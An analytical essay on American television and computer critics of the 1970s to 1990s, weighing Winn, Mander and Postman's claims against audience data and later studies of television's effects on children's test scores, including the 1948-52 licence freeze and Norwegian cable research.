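# The Television and Computer Critics of the 1980s and 1990s, and the Idea of a Moral Panic over Media

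## Who the critics were and how to judge them

Between the late 1970s and 2000, some American writers argued that television, and then the computer, was damaging schools, public life and children's minds. They wrote for general readers, and several of their books sold well. The best known, Neil Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), was translated into eight languages and sold 200,000 copies, according to the New York Times obituary *Neil Postman, 72, Mass Media Critic, Dies*.

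Later researchers have placed such books in a longer history of alarm over new media. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) counts the worry over television as one of a series of "technology panics", periods when the general public becomes intensely concerned about one technology. Sociologists have a wider term, moral panic, for a surge of public concern out of proportion to the harm. Whether that term fits these writers depends on what they claimed and how much of it was right.

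### The authors

- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and the forerunner of the later computer critics, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*.
- 1977: Marie Winn, a journalist, published *The Plug-In Drug*, on television and family life.
- 1978: Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive, published *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television*.
- 1985: Neil Postman, a professor at New York University, published *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, on television and public debate.
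- 1986: Theodore Roszak, a historian, published *The Cult of Information*, on the inflated reputation of computers.
- 1990 and 1992: Postman turned to computers, first in a speech and then in the book *Technopoly*.
- 1994: Sven Birkerts, a literary critic, published *The Gutenberg Elegies*, on the fate of reading.
- 1995: Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist, published *Silicon Snake Oil*, against the enthusiasm for the Internet.
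- 1997: Todd Oppenheimer, a journalist, published "The Computer Delusion" in the *Atlantic Monthly*, on computers in schools.
- 1998: Jane Healy, an educational psychologist, published *Failure to Connect*, on children and software.

Winn and Mander came to the subject by different routes. Winn became interested in the late 1960s, when she noticed her two small children's slack jaws and glazed eyes as they watched television, according to the Los Angeles Times' 1987 profile *And Can You Survive Without TV?* Mander had experience persuading the public. The Lannan Foundation's *Jerry Mander* credits him with campaigns for the Sierra Club and Planned Parenthood, and *The Limits of Television* summarizes his conclusion that nobody could reform the medium.

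Postman was an outsider to computing. Postman (1990) admitted to the German Informatics Society, in *Informing Ourselves to Death*, that he knew little more about computers than the average person. He added that Weizenbaum was the only computer expert he had ever heard speak seriously about the disadvantages of computers. Stoll, by contrast, had used computer networks for years, according to Elon University's archive of early predictions about the Internet.

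### Television and computers at the time

Television had reached almost everyone before Winn published. The audience-research company Nielsen (1979) found at least one set in 98% of American households in September 1978, and two or more in 48%. About 18% of television homes had cable. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tune In 7 Hours a Day, Nielsen Says* (1989) and Nielsen Media Research's *2000 Report on Television* (2000) show that over the next twenty years the time sets were on rose modestly while the number of channels multiplied.

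| | Late 1970s | Late 1980s | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the set was on in an average TV home, per day | 6 h 13 min | 6 h 55 min | 7 h 24 min |
| Channels a TV home could receive | ten or more in 38% of homes | 27.7 on average | 57 on average |
| Source | Nielsen | Los Angeles Times | Nielsen Media Research |

The table lists viewing hours for whole households, and mistaking the household figure of seven hours a day for a child's viewing more than doubles the child's hours. In October 1999 children aged 2 to 11 watched 19 hours 40 minutes a week, or under three hours a day, while women over 55 watched more than 41 hours a week. For the mid-1980s, Orben gives a children's figure of 14 hours 40 minutes a week.

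People also did not watch most of the channels they could receive. Homes with nine or ten channels in 1983 used an average of 5.3 of them in a week, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Americans watching more TV*. In the late 1990s, with 57 channels available, the number in use had levelled off at between 10 and 13. Three commercial networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, took nearly all viewing in television's first decades, but basic cable's share of the evening audience then rose from 6% in 1984–85 to 41% in 1998–99. A critic writing in 1977 therefore had great difficulty telling the effects of television itself from the effects of what three companies chose to broadcast.

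Computers spread later and much less evenly. *Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger, 1999), a Census Bureau report, found computers in 8.2% of homes in 1984, 15.0% in 1989, 22.8% in 1993 and 36.6% in 1997. The share passed half in 2000, reaching 51% in the bureau's August survey, according to the US government's International Information Programs. More children used computers at school than at home. In 1997, 70.8% of enrolled children used a computer at school, but only 22.6% of children aged 3 to 17 used the Internet anywhere.

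Winn and Mander were writing about television, which nearly every reader had at home, while Roszak was writing about a machine that perhaps one home in ten had. Much of what the computer critics wrote therefore had to be forecast. The evidence they might have used was also hard to interpret, because computer ownership rose with income. Newburger found that in 1997, 75.9% of households with incomes of $75,000 or more had a computer, against 15.6% of those below $25,000. Comparing children who had a computer at home with children who did not therefore largely meant comparing richer children with poorer ones.

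### The terms of the argument

A *medium claim* holds that a technology has an effect because of its form, whatever content it carries. Marie Winn makes one in *What Television Chases Out of Life*, an extract from the 2002 edition of *The Plug-In Drug*, when she discusses the harm of viewing "regardless of program content". A *content claim* attributes the effect to particular programmes, software or uses, such as the claim that violent cartoons make children hit each other. Better programmes would remedy a harm that comes from content but not one that comes from the form, because even the best programmes would share it.

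*Displacement* is the loss or gain that comes from what people would otherwise have done with the time. A child who watches television for an hour instead of reading loses an hour of reading practice. Winn relies heavily on this idea. She quotes the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who thought the main danger of the screen was that it prevented the talks, games and family arguments through which children learn. Displacement doesn't fit neatly into either of the other categories. It doesn't depend on the content of the programme, and it hardly depends on the form of television, because any absorbing pastime would use up the same hour. A child may also gain from displacement if the alternative was sitting alone with nothing to do.

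*Technological determinism* is the view that technology is the main cause of social change and affects everyone in the same way. An example is the claim that the printing press by itself produced the modern nation wherever it arrived. Orben finds this assumption behind both utopian hopes for new media and fears about them.

Postman came close to determinism. In *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, Postman (1998) compared a new medium to a drop of red dye in a beaker of water, which colours every molecule, and concluded that a new medium "changes everything". But in the same talk he insisted that every new technology helps some people, harms others and leaves a few unaffected. This is hard to reconcile with an effect that is the same for everyone, and it makes him a less consistent determinist than the dye comparison suggests.

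Most early research on television compared heavy viewers with light viewers, who also tend to differ in income, schooling and home life. A *natural experiment* partly avoids this problem by using an accident of history to compare similar people with and without exposure. Winn cites one from a small Canadian town, which researchers called "Notel", where geography had kept television out for a decade after it reached comparable towns. The researchers tested the children before television arrived and again afterwards.

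Studies of this kind report their results in *standard deviations* (SD), a unit for the spread of scores. Researchers take the difference between the average scores of the two groups and divide it by the SD, which puts results from different tests on one scale:

effect in SD = (average with exposure − average without exposure) ÷ SD of the scores

On the usual IQ scale, one standard deviation (SD) is 15 points, so a loss of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that loss would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, and a loss of 0.5 SD would move the same child to about the 31st. An average loss of 0.1 SD may mean that every child lost a little, or that one child in ten lost a full SD and the rest lost nothing.

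### Four tests of fairness

The simplest test is whether a critic's claim was true, but some of the claims were too vague to be proved false. Postman told the German computer scientists that television would probably make school teachers obsolete "in the long run". He gave no date, so employment figures from any particular year cannot disprove his prediction.

Whether the claim was justified by the evidence available in 1977 is a separate question, since Winn could not have known about a study from 1986. She found that most advice to parents dealt with what children watched and little of it with the act of watching, so she did her own research. This was a good reason to raise an alarm, but it didn't justify much certainty.

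Claims about the state of the evidence are different because only work that existed when they were made can refute them. In July 1997, Oppenheimer argued in *The Computer Delusion* that there was no good evidence that most uses of computers significantly improved teaching and learning. A study from 2005 cannot make that false. Oppenheimer went further in a later book, *The Flickering Mind*, which concluded that putting computers in classrooms had been almost entirely wasteful, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why computers have not saved the classroom*. Later evidence can contradict that conclusion.

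The third test is whether a claim's scope is right in terms of which users, how much use and what content it covers, since a claim can be true of some people but not of everyone. The education writer Alfie Kohn complained of "sweeping denigrations of television" and quoted Postman's statement that viewing "requires no skills and develops no skills". One programme that teaches some children to count is enough to refute that statement, even if most programmes teach them nothing. Winn was more careful in conversation, telling the Los Angeles Times, "Obviously, not every child gets hooked."

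The last test is whether the critic weighed the benefits. *Amusing Ourselves to Death* does badly here, even by an admirer's account. The reviewer in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is TV reshaping American culture in its own fluffy image?* recommended it warmly but remarked that it made no pretence of balance. According to an equally favourable review of Winn's *The Plug-in Drug*, she believes television has no redeeming features.

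The critics conceded more outside their books. Winn enjoyed *Hill Street Blues* and thought television was a less damaging way to relax than Valium. Postman told an interviewer "I am not a Luddite" and said he was perfectly aware of technology's benefits, according to Teachers College, Columbia University's *Educator, Author, and Social Critic Neil Postman Dies* (2003). Stoll said in a 1995 remark, preserved by Elon University, that he was not against the Internet and only wanted people to be more sceptical about it.

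People who read only the book may never see a concession its author made in an interview. But a warning about one danger need not list every advantage. Leaving out the advantages matters most when an author claims that a technology does more harm than good or, like Mander, wants to abolish it.

An invented case shows how a claim can pass one test and fail another. Suppose that calculator watches become popular in 1980. A newspaper columnist who has seen one nephew struggle with long division says that the watches make children worse at arithmetic. A paediatrician who has read five careful studies, all with the same finding, says that the watches disturb children's sleep. Twenty years later, large trials show that the watches lowered arithmetic scores by 0.1 SD but had no effect on sleep. The five studies had all happened to recruit children who slept badly before they owned a watch.

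The columnist made a lucky guess, and the paediatrician made a reasonable error. If the loss in arithmetic turns out to occur only in children under eight, the columnist was wrong about which children were affected. Neither mentioned that children with watches were more often on time for school.

### Forecasts and value judgements

Much of what these critics wrote was value judgement rather than prediction. In his 1998 talk Postman said that "television has humiliated the word" and that the computer would perhaps degrade community life. The remark about computers combines a prediction, which researchers could check by counting club memberships or visits between neighbours, with a judgement that the change would be for the worse. The remark about television is nearly all judgement. Surveys might show that people read fewer books or that politicians speak in shorter sentences than they used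 to, but they couldn't show that a culture of print is better than a culture of pictures. People who agree on every figure can still disagree about that because they want different things from a culture.

A preference for print rests partly on beliefs about the past, which can be checked. The Christian Science Monitor quotes Postman's claim that American public discourse in the age of print was "generally coherent, serious and rational". If nineteenth-century newspapers and stump speeches were full of abuse and nonsense, his preference loses some of its support. The fair way to judge a critic's statement is to score only the parts that evidence could contradict, and to treat the rest as values that readers may or may not share.

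Such a preference therefore cannot be proved right by a rise in screen time or wrong by a study that finds no damage to test scores. Winn described television to the Los Angeles Times as "a quality-of-life issue". A family that gave up its card games for evening television, and misses them, has lost something whether or not anyone's reading suffered.

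## The claim that television harms by its form, whatever it shows

Winn, Mander and Postman all argued that television's form does harm, whatever the program. Winn worried about children, Mander about the human mind and democracy, and Postman about the way Americans discussed public business. Their arguments also start from different premises, so an objection that refutes one may have little force against another.

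### Winn on the act of watching

Winn told the Los Angeles Times in 1987 that television pushed out reading, music and homework, but that she was mainly bothered by "the one-way nature of television". A child who talks or plays with someone gets a response and has to respond in turn, whereas a television programme goes on whatever the child does. If children learn to deal with people through that exchange, hours of viewing leave them with less practice, and a documentary about whales reduces it as much as a cartoon does.

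But books are one-way too, and Winn counted reading among the worthwhile activities that television displaced. She therefore needs some other difference between reading and viewing, such as the effort of turning words into pictures. Otherwise she must rely on the argument that television displaces better activities, which hardly depends on its form.

She also told the newspaper that children have "a variety of vulnerabilities", and that a family often has at least one child who watches with excessive attention and is hard to distract. This claim is more modest than the title *The Plug-In Drug* suggests, and harder to test, because an average across all children can hide an effect on some of them. The favourable review *The Plug-in Drug* called her evidence "very damning" but her arguments "not terribly rigorous". The second criticism is fair, because she doesn't show why television's being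 one-way makes it harmful.

### Mander's four arguments

In *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television*, Mander (1978) argued that a country that accepts television also settles who will run it, what it will do to viewers and what kind of politics will follow. He compared it to a country that keeps an army, which will get generals who like fighting and are good at it, however much people ask for gentler ones. He was arguing against the view, which he thought most Americans held, that a technology is a neutral tool that does good or harm according to who uses it.

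Mander's argument about the "mediation of experience" hardly mentions television. He argued that most Americans live in surroundings that other people designed. His five-year-old son once asked him who had built Mount Tamalpais, near San Francisco. People who no longer see for themselves where water or fruit comes from have to take an expert's word for it. Mander concluded that they cannot easily tell true claims from false ones, and that television made this existing problem worse.

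Mander then turned to who controls television, under the title "the colonization of experience". American advertisers spent more than $25 billion a year, nearly as much as the country spent on higher education, and by 1977 a minute of prime-time television cost $125,000. Only rich companies could afford that, and they advertised to become richer. They also needed people to want their products. Because television was so good at creating wants, Mander thought it inevitable that a few corporations would run it.

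The most alarming argument concerns the body and mind. Mander claimed that the set's artificial light affects viewers' health, that watching resembles hypnosis, and that television images bypass conscious thought and replace the images people would form for themselves. He added that these effects suit the people in control.

Of Mander's four arguments, the one about television's "inherent biases" is the most purely about the medium. Mander held that television loses subtle detail, cuts events off from their time and place, and favours whatever is sharp, fast and unusual. He had watched this happen in 1972 at Black Mesa, Arizona, where Hopi elders were fighting a strip mine on land they held sacred. A network crew made a sympathetic four-minute report that showed cranes and officials in suits alongside old people talking about the Great Spirit. A power company's commercial about the energy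 crisis followed immediately. Mander thought the elders had come across as tragic and a little silly. He decided that he could not have made a better report himself, though he could have sold a car or a stereo in one minute. Mander (1984), in *Arguments for the Elimination of Television*, gives a similar example about logging in Borneo, in which viewers learn that builders need the wood but do not come to care about the forest.

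The Black Mesa story proves less than Mander thought, because he compared four minutes of network news with direct experience of the place. A fair comparison would set the broadcast against a newspaper report that takes four minutes to read, which might have made the elders look just as odd.

His standard of evidence was also loose. He mocked researchers for testing whether cheese is the best bait for mice, because he thought people should trust what they see. In the same chapter, he wrote that his eight-year-old son woke one night to find himself standing at a window, facing the full moon, and he treated this as a sign of the moon's power over the body. If personal experience is enough, then a viewer who feels well after an evening of television would count as evidence against his claims about health and hypnosis.

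Mander concluded that television "must be gotten rid of totally". The magazine Mother Earth News serialised *Four Arguments* in full. Brian Martin later considered what a campaign against television would involve, and observed that activists had targeted nuclear power but seldom television.

### Postman on public discussion

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), Postman started from the idea that the form of a medium limits what people can conveniently say with it. His simplest example is that nobody can do philosophy with smoke signals. An example closer to television is William Howard Taft, the American president who weighed three hundred pounds. Taft's shape was irrelevant to voters who read his words, but Postman thought it would have overwhelmed those words on television.

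He argued next that people learn from their main medium what counts as truth. A chief in a West African society without writing settles a dispute by finding the right proverb, but a modern court would not take seriously a jury that gave its verdict as a proverb. Postman once watched university examiners object to a footnote that cited a conversation in a hotel. The candidate had witnesses and pointed out that nobody was likely to check his three hundred references to published works, but the examiners still wanted a book or an article. This extends Postman's argument from what a medium can carry to what people come to expect everywhere.

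Postman argues that print taught Americans to expect argument, because a written sentence has to assert something and a reader can compare it with the sentence before. As evidence, he cites literacy rates of 89 to 95% among men in Massachusetts and Connecticut between 1640 and 1700, and the sale of more than 100,000 copies of Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* within about two months in 1776. He also describes an 1854 debate in Peoria, Illinois, where Stephen Douglas spoke for three hours. Abraham Lincoln then sent the audience home to dinner, and they came back for four more hours of talk.

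Network television showed pictures in shots that lasted 3.5 seconds on average. Postman objected that television had made entertainment "the natural format for the representation of all experience", including war and elections. He did not mind television being entertaining in itself.

Postman's best-known example is "Now . . . this", the phrase a newsreader uses to move from one item to the next. In a passage that WNYC Studios quoted on air, he wrote that a newsreader can erase even the most brutal murder or devastating earthquake from our minds with those words. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University who counted Postman as a mentor, told WNYC that Postman cared about these transitions because they show how television relates events to one another, and he found that it did not relate them at all. Postman called the result a kind of talk that "abandons logic, reason, sequence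 and rules of contradiction".

Finally, Postman argued that television also shaped public life off the screen. Because Americans went to television for everything from baseball scores to presidential speeches, preachers, teachers and candidates copied its manner. One of his examples is a Catholic priest and disc jockey near Chicago who mixed religious teaching with rock music. He concluded that public discussion had become "dangerous nonsense", and that Americans were drifting towards the world of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where pleasure keeps people docile and nobody needs to ban a book.

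### How far each of them condemned television

| | Winn | Mander | Postman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the harm | One-way attention | The technology and the companies it serves | Moving pictures and the demand for amusement |
| What suffers | Children and family life | Direct experience, health and democracy | News, politics, religion and education |
| What the critic would spare | Some adult relaxation | Nothing | Light entertainment, and company for people alone |
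| Remedy | A trial week without television | Abolition | Teaching people what television does |

Only Mander condemned all television. Postman wrote that "the best things on television are its junk", because nobody mistakes junk for serious discussion. *Still Amusing Ourselves to Death*, Law & Liberty's tribute for the thirtieth anniversary of Postman's book, quotes his view that *60 Minutes* and *Sesame Street* threatened public health, while the action series *The A-Team* and the comedy *Cheers* did not.

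He also denied that he was making a "total assault on television". He granted that it comforted elderly and sick people and anyone alone in a motel room, and that it might have turned opinion against racism and the Vietnam War. His argument did not depend on television damaging anyone's mental capacities, although he suspected that new media did change them. The Christian Science Monitor's judgement that the book made no pretence of balance is therefore a little too strong, although these concessions fill only a page or two. The charge of blanket condemnation fits what Postman wrote about news, politics, religion and education, but not what he wrote about entertainment.

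### The age of print

Postman's contrast depends on a flattering picture of the age of print. Walter Goodman, who reviewed the book for the New York Times, pointed out that the Lincoln–Douglas debates and the sermons of Jonathan Edwards were extraordinary even in their own time. In 2024 a writer in The New Republic likewise complained that Postman tended to compare the best of the past with what is ordinary in the present.

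Postman's own writing contains more evidence against him. Bands played at the Lincoln–Douglas debates, hawkers sold their wares, and both speakers resorted to name-calling. The revivalist George Whitefield reputedly moved his listeners to tears just by pronouncing the word "Mesopotamia". Benjamin Harris, who printed an early newspaper in Boston, had previously used a London paper to spread the story of a Catholic plot that did not exist. The literacy figures are weaker evidence for his case than they seem, because historians drew them mostly from signatures, and a man who could sign his name may never have followed an argument in print.

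Later accounts also exaggerate the length of the Lincoln-Douglas debates. The New Republic article describes a three-hour speech and an hour's rebuttal for each man, and Law & Liberty describes the debates as nearly day-long. By Postman's account, the first debate of 1858 lasted three hours in total, and the seven-hour debate was the earlier one at Peoria.

*Amusement Goes Supernova*, a sympathetic 2026 rereading of Postman in Front Porch Republic, attacks the link between print and reason. Its author, who trained in philosophy, asks whether a nursery rhyme has meaning in the same way as a policy brief. The author also sees a problem in Postman's history. Postman blamed the telegraph for the first flood of irrelevant news, but the telegraph carried only words, so by his account pictures were not the original cause. Postman answered that print would have withstood the telegraph if photography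 had not arrived at almost the same time, but nobody can check that guess.

Postman had a better answer, which was that print once had a monopoly. From the seventeenth century to the late nineteenth, Americans had access to little else, so anyone who wanted a large public had to put a case into sentences. This claim is weaker than "generally coherent, serious and rational", but Goodman's objection does not refute it, because it does not require the public to have been wise or the sentences to have been true.

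### Serious television

Postman also held that "serious television" is a contradiction in terms. The New Republic writer answers with *Harvest of Shame*, a 1960 documentary on the terrible conditions of American farmworkers, and with television's coverage of the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War. The writer thinks newspapers and books could hardly have had the same immediate effect.

Mander had met this objection in 1971, when he warned two groups of campaigners that television was harming them and they replied by citing the civil rights and antiwar movements. He later decided that those movements were exceptions because they had attracted cameras through confrontation, which would not suit a group that wanted new zoning laws. The remark is shrewd, but it concerns what news editors chose to film, and they could have chosen differently.

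Postman tested his claim on a harder case, the eighty-minute discussion that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983 after *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war. The discussion had no background music or commercials, and its six eminent guests included Henry Kissinger, Elie Wiesel and Carl Sagan. Each man spoke in turn for about five minutes, and none had to respond to the others. Postman heard performances rather than arguments and counterarguments.

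His description is convincing, but a discussion run like that would have been just as disjointed on the radio. Postman also admitted that William Buckley's programme *Firing Line* sometimes showed people in the act of thinking, and that complex talk works "tolerably well" if one camera stays on the speaker. His complaint was that most viewers will not choose to watch it. This changes the claim a good deal, because it means that television can carry an argument but viewers with a choice prefer something livelier.

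In the twentieth-anniversary edition, Postman's son Andrew reports that a class of students searched for a channel that was not just entertainment. The only good example they found was C-SPAN, which broadcasts the proceedings of Congress and which, one student said, "no one watches". C-SPAN shows that serious television is possible, but its small audience, if the student was right, supports the claim that such television will rarely prevail.

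### The audience

All three critics have faced the complaint that they imagined viewers as helpless. A writer in the media journal Jump Cut accused another television critic, Todd Gitlin, of treating home audiences as mindless sponges in a trance. Zwaga (1992) recorded eight families as they watched and found that television often served as "moving wallpaper" behind the rest of family life. Eight families are too few to show how common this is. If it is common, it undermines Mander's claim about hypnosis. It also weakens the displacement argument, because a family that chats through a programme has not lost its conversation. Winn can reply that she was thinking of the one child who does not look away. Postman's argument is barely affected because it concerns how people conduct public business, and a candidate may copy television's style even if half the audience is not paying attention.

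American Heritage's *Where the Media Critics Went Wrong* objects to the claim on historical grounds. The magazine's website dates the essay July 2026, but it is probably a reprint of a 1988 essay by the journalist Walter Karp. It describes critics of the 1940s and 1950s who had seen wartime propaganda work and expected television to produce a conformist, obedient public. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld warned of a "narcotizing dysfunction", and the social psychologist Theodor Adorno thought popular entertainment carried a message of "unreflecting obedience". But the 1960s brought a vast revival of political activity that helped drive two presidents from office. The essay argues that this happened because commercial television had to please an audience that believed in democracy, and so filled the screen with crooked sheriffs and dishonest judges.

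This is a good argument against Lazarsfeld and Adorno, but Winn, Mander and Postman wrote after the 1960s and knew about the protests. Postman feared distraction more than obedience, and a distracted public can still rebel. The essay is stronger against Mander, who thought television prepared people for autocratic rule. He answered that the sixties were "the flash of light before the bulb goes out", and that the public had since gone back to its living rooms. But that answer counts both protest and quiet as evidence for his theory. The essay also cannot show that television made nobody passive, because the protesters may have been the people who watched least, and it does not compare them with anyone else.

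### Ownership and money

In *The postman always rings twice*, the critic Rob Horning calls Postman's arguments "basically reactionary" because they stop short of criticising capitalism. Horning thinks Postman assumed that people prefer amusement to thought, and so treated a struggle over power as a matter of each viewer resisting temptation. People who accept that view will try to correct their own habits when they could be passing laws.

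Postman said he had learned from critics who blamed the decline on capitalism, but he thought they had explained only a small part of it. He also wrote that television reached its "full potentialities" in America because of liberal democracy and a relatively free market. In a country with one station, no commercials and mostly talking heads, he noted, the same machine was "an entirely different medium".

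That passage weakens the claim about the medium more than most of his opponents have. It contradicts Mander's view that the technology allows only one kind of owner. It also means that Postman was describing American commercial television, where a programme that bores its viewers loses money. The cultural critic Raymond Williams (1975), in *Television*, had already asked whether people who blame a technology are really talking about its uses, or about institutions that could change. Postman partly was, since money would explain the short shots, the cheerful newsreaders and the scheduling of *Firing Line* at least as well as the nature of the picture does.

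This charge does not apply to Mander, who made ownership one of his four arguments. The word "reactionary" describes Postman's sympathies but does not settle whether he was right. Horning in fact finds little to dispute in Postman's general principles, such as the rule that every technology has drawbacks.

### Why readers return to Postman

A writer for The New Republic was so hostile to Postman's book in 1985 that they did not read it, but changed their mind decades later. The writer still thinks Postman idealised the past, but agrees with him that the demand for constant amusement corrupts work that needs patience. A contributor to Law & Liberty recalls the 1988 presidential debate in which the moderator asked Michael Dukakis whether he would favour the death penalty for the killer if his wife were raped and murdered. Andrew Postman reports one professor's estimate that twenty-three students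 in a class of twenty-five will write papers that praise the book or take up its ideas.

These examples suggest that readers recognise their own world in the book, which is weaker evidence of decline than a measurement would be. Horning suspects that readers are responding to a mood of "righteous despair" that would suit any period of upheaval. The examples also come from people who went looking for them, and nobody in these essays counts the counterexamples, such as thoughtful broadcasts from 1988 or foolish speeches from 1858.

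The Front Porch Republic article finds Postman's book by turns "laughable, prophetic, and understated", though the writer had expected it to be outdated. The writer laughed at Postman's description of television as the command centre of American culture, but found it eerily accurate after replacing "television" with "the Internet". The article also points out that the Internet has revived writing, but most of what people write there falls well short of Postman's standards. If a medium full of text can be as trivial as television, pictures can't be the main cause of the triviality. Speed, quantity and the competition for attention seem more likely.

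### A careful programme on the same screen

Educational television is the hardest case for a medium claim, which implies that a carefully planned lesson does as much damage as a cartoon.

Postman allowed that *The Voyage of the Mimi*, a public television series about a scientific voyage, might teach pupils something about whales and navigation, but he thought it would also teach them that anything worth learning can be entertaining. He expected children raised on *Sesame Street* to find an ordinary classroom "stale and flat", and their teachers to respond by cutting down on reading and explanation. The Front Porch Republic article objects that learning is not necessarily worse for being enjoyable. On this view, harm comes only when an easy lesson replaces a harder one that would have taught more.

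An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose researchers randomly assign young children to three groups for a year. One group watches an hour of a carefully made educational programme each day, another watches an hour of cartoons, and the third watches no television and spends the hour as their families choose. The researchers then follow all the children through several years of school.

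- If both groups of viewers fall behind the non-viewers by the same amount, the medium claim stands.
- If both fall behind, but the cartoon viewers fall further, form and content both matter, and Winn's phrase "regardless of program content" is too strong.
- If the viewers of the educational programme do as well as the non-viewers or better, the medium claim is false for whatever the researchers measured.

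Which critic's claim a study tests depends on what it measures. If *Sesame Street* viewers had better vocabularies and played more easily with other children, that would count against Winn. Better vocabulary would not count against Postman, who had already conceded that children pick up facts. To refute him, researchers would have to find that these viewers later sit through a plain explanation, or a book without pictures, as willingly as anyone else. No study of children could settle his larger claim about public life. That would require comparing countries that run television differently. If citizens who grew up with long, uninterrupted discussions on a public channel argued no better than Americans did, Postman's case would be much stronger.

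The early evidence on educational programmes was thin. Well before the larger study of *Sesame Street*'s first viewers, the Wilson Quarterly reported that some researchers could find no effect of the programme on later school performance. *The Electric Company* helped second-graders in the lower half of their classes, though two years of viewing seemed to help no more than one. These results are modest support for the programmes' makers, but they fit even less well with the claim that television harms by its form, which implies a loss and doesn't explain why one series would help weaker readers.

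## Whether television harmed children's learning

Critics who thought television damaged children's learning could point out that children who watched a great deal did worse at school on average, and that scores on the SAT, the main American college entrance test, were falling. According to the essay *Killing the Messenger*, SAT scores held steady or rose from 1952 to 1963, but the verbal average then fell from 478 to 460 by 1970 and was lower still by 1977. The teenagers who took the test in those years were the first to have grown up with television, and Winn was one of several writers who linked the falling scores to television.

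Part of the fall in SAT scores came from a change in who took the test. More teenagers stayed in education during the 1960s, so more students with weak skills took it. Turnbull (1985), in *Student Change, Program Change*, thought this explained the early part of the decline fairly well. Researchers found no comparable change in the test-takers to explain the fall in the 1970s. *Changes in the Verbal Abilities of High School Seniors* (1977) also reports that the average reading score declined between 1960 and 1972 among all high school seniors, not just those who took the SAT.

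Teenagers had become worse readers, but television was only one of many changes. *What do other researchers have to say about the recent trends*, a summary of the research by the Mackinac Center, a think tank, attributes perhaps a fifth of the decline in test scores to the ethnic mix of the test-takers and ranks family size next. It also places most of the decline among students born before 1963. This weakens the case against television, because younger children grew up with at least as much of it and scores stopped falling.

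Comparing heavy and light viewers is no more reliable. In *Does Television Rot Your Brain?*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) did this in two ways for the same American pupils, using test scores from a 1965 national survey. When they adjusted for family background, such as race and the parents' education, each extra daily hour of viewing was associated with scores 0.010 standard deviations higher. When they adjusted instead for signs of wealth, such as a telephone, a refrigerator or a car, each extra hour was associated with scores 0.028 standard deviations lower.

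One result made television look harmful, because children of educated parents watched less and scored better. The other made it look helpful, because children in homes with more appliances watched more and also scored better. Both results were statistically significant, so a researcher could have published either.

### The freeze on television licences

In September 1948 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped granting television licences because stations in neighbouring markets were interfering with each other, and it did not resume until April 1952. This accidentally created a natural experiment, because some cities already had television when the freeze began while others had to wait.

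In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) combined the dates when television stations opened with 1965 test scores from a survey known as the Coleman Study. They used scores from more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12, most of them born in 1954, 1951 and 1948 respectively.

Gentzkow and Shapiro compared age groups within each market, because television reached big, rich markets first and comparing early cities with late ones would have been misleading. In a city that got television in 1954, the sixth-graders had grown up with it all their lives, the ninth-graders from the age of three and the twelfth-graders from the age of six. If early viewing damaged learning, the twelfth-graders there should have done unusually well for their grade. In a city that had television from 1948, all three grades grew up with it, so their scores give a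 baseline for how the grades compare when exposure is the same. Subtracting the differences between grades in the 1948 city from those in the 1954 city leaves the effect of television.

Because a family needed a set to watch television at home, the economists also estimated how many years a typical child in each county had one at home between the ages of two and six. Families who bought a set early may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, so the economists used only the differences in ownership that resulted from when the local station opened.

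Each extra preschool year with television raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations (SD), which is too little to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 SD a year. The estimates for reading (+0.06) and general knowledge (+0.07) were higher and close to statistical significance, while the estimate for mathematics was slightly negative. The gains in verbal skills, reading and general knowledge were larger for children who did not speak English at home. The average gain was 0.04 SD for children whose mothers had not finished high school and 0.01 SD for those whose mothers had, a difference within the margin of error.

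For a child with six preschool years of television, the result on an IQ scale would be:

central estimate: +0.02 SD × 6 years × 15 points = +1.8 points

largest loss not ruled out: −0.03 SD × 6 years × 15 points = −2.7 points

This sum depends on treating school tests as IQ tests and on every year adding the same amount. It also goes beyond the data, because Gentzkow and Shapiro counted at most five years of exposure. Where a station opened late, the oldest pupils typically had only about one year less of television at home, so multiplying by six extrapolates far from a small difference. The margin of error is equally wide in the other direction, so the data are also consistent with a gain of about seven points over six years.

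Gentzkow and Shapiro called their results strong evidence against the view that television harms young children's development. That is right for the kind of damage the title *The Plug-In Drug* suggests, but too strong for moderate harm, because a loss of 2.7 points would matter. One Norwegian estimate puts the gain from a year of schooling at 3.7 points.

The comparison also doesn't test the effect of watching television later in childhood. Almost every pupil in the study could receive television by the age of six, so the economists were comparing an early start with a later one. If watching at the age of ten did damage, it would have affected all the pupils and would not have shown up in the results. The preschoolers of the 1950s also probably watched fairly little. A small survey in San Francisco in 1958 put weekday viewing at 0.7 hours for three-year-olds and 2.3 hours for five-year-olds.

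In their 2006 paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro used census records to look at people who first got television between the ages of 7 and 18, and again found no evidence of harm. But the census gave only each person's state of birth, which made their exposure to television hard to estimate. Gentzkow and Shapiro interpreted two smaller Canadian studies, including the one of "Notel" that Winn cited, as showing no strong effects on mental skills and weak signs that television improved young children's vocabulary.

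### Commercial television in Norway

Norwegian researchers did find a loss in children's learning. Until 1981 the state broadcaster, NRK, had a monopoly, and most people could receive only its single channel. The government then allowed cable networks to carry satellite channels, and cable reached about 40% of the population by 2004. NRK's own comparison in 1993 found that the main cable channels were 75% entertainment and 10% advertising, while NRK carried no advertisements and gave almost 40% of its schedule to news, documentaries, science and similar programmes.

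Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2016), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, studied about 600,000 Norwegians born between 1974 and 1987. They added up the cable coverage in each person's birthplace over that person's first 18 years, using the birthplace because a family that wanted cable could have moved to get it. They then compared people born in different years in the same municipality, and allowed for trends in the surrounding county.

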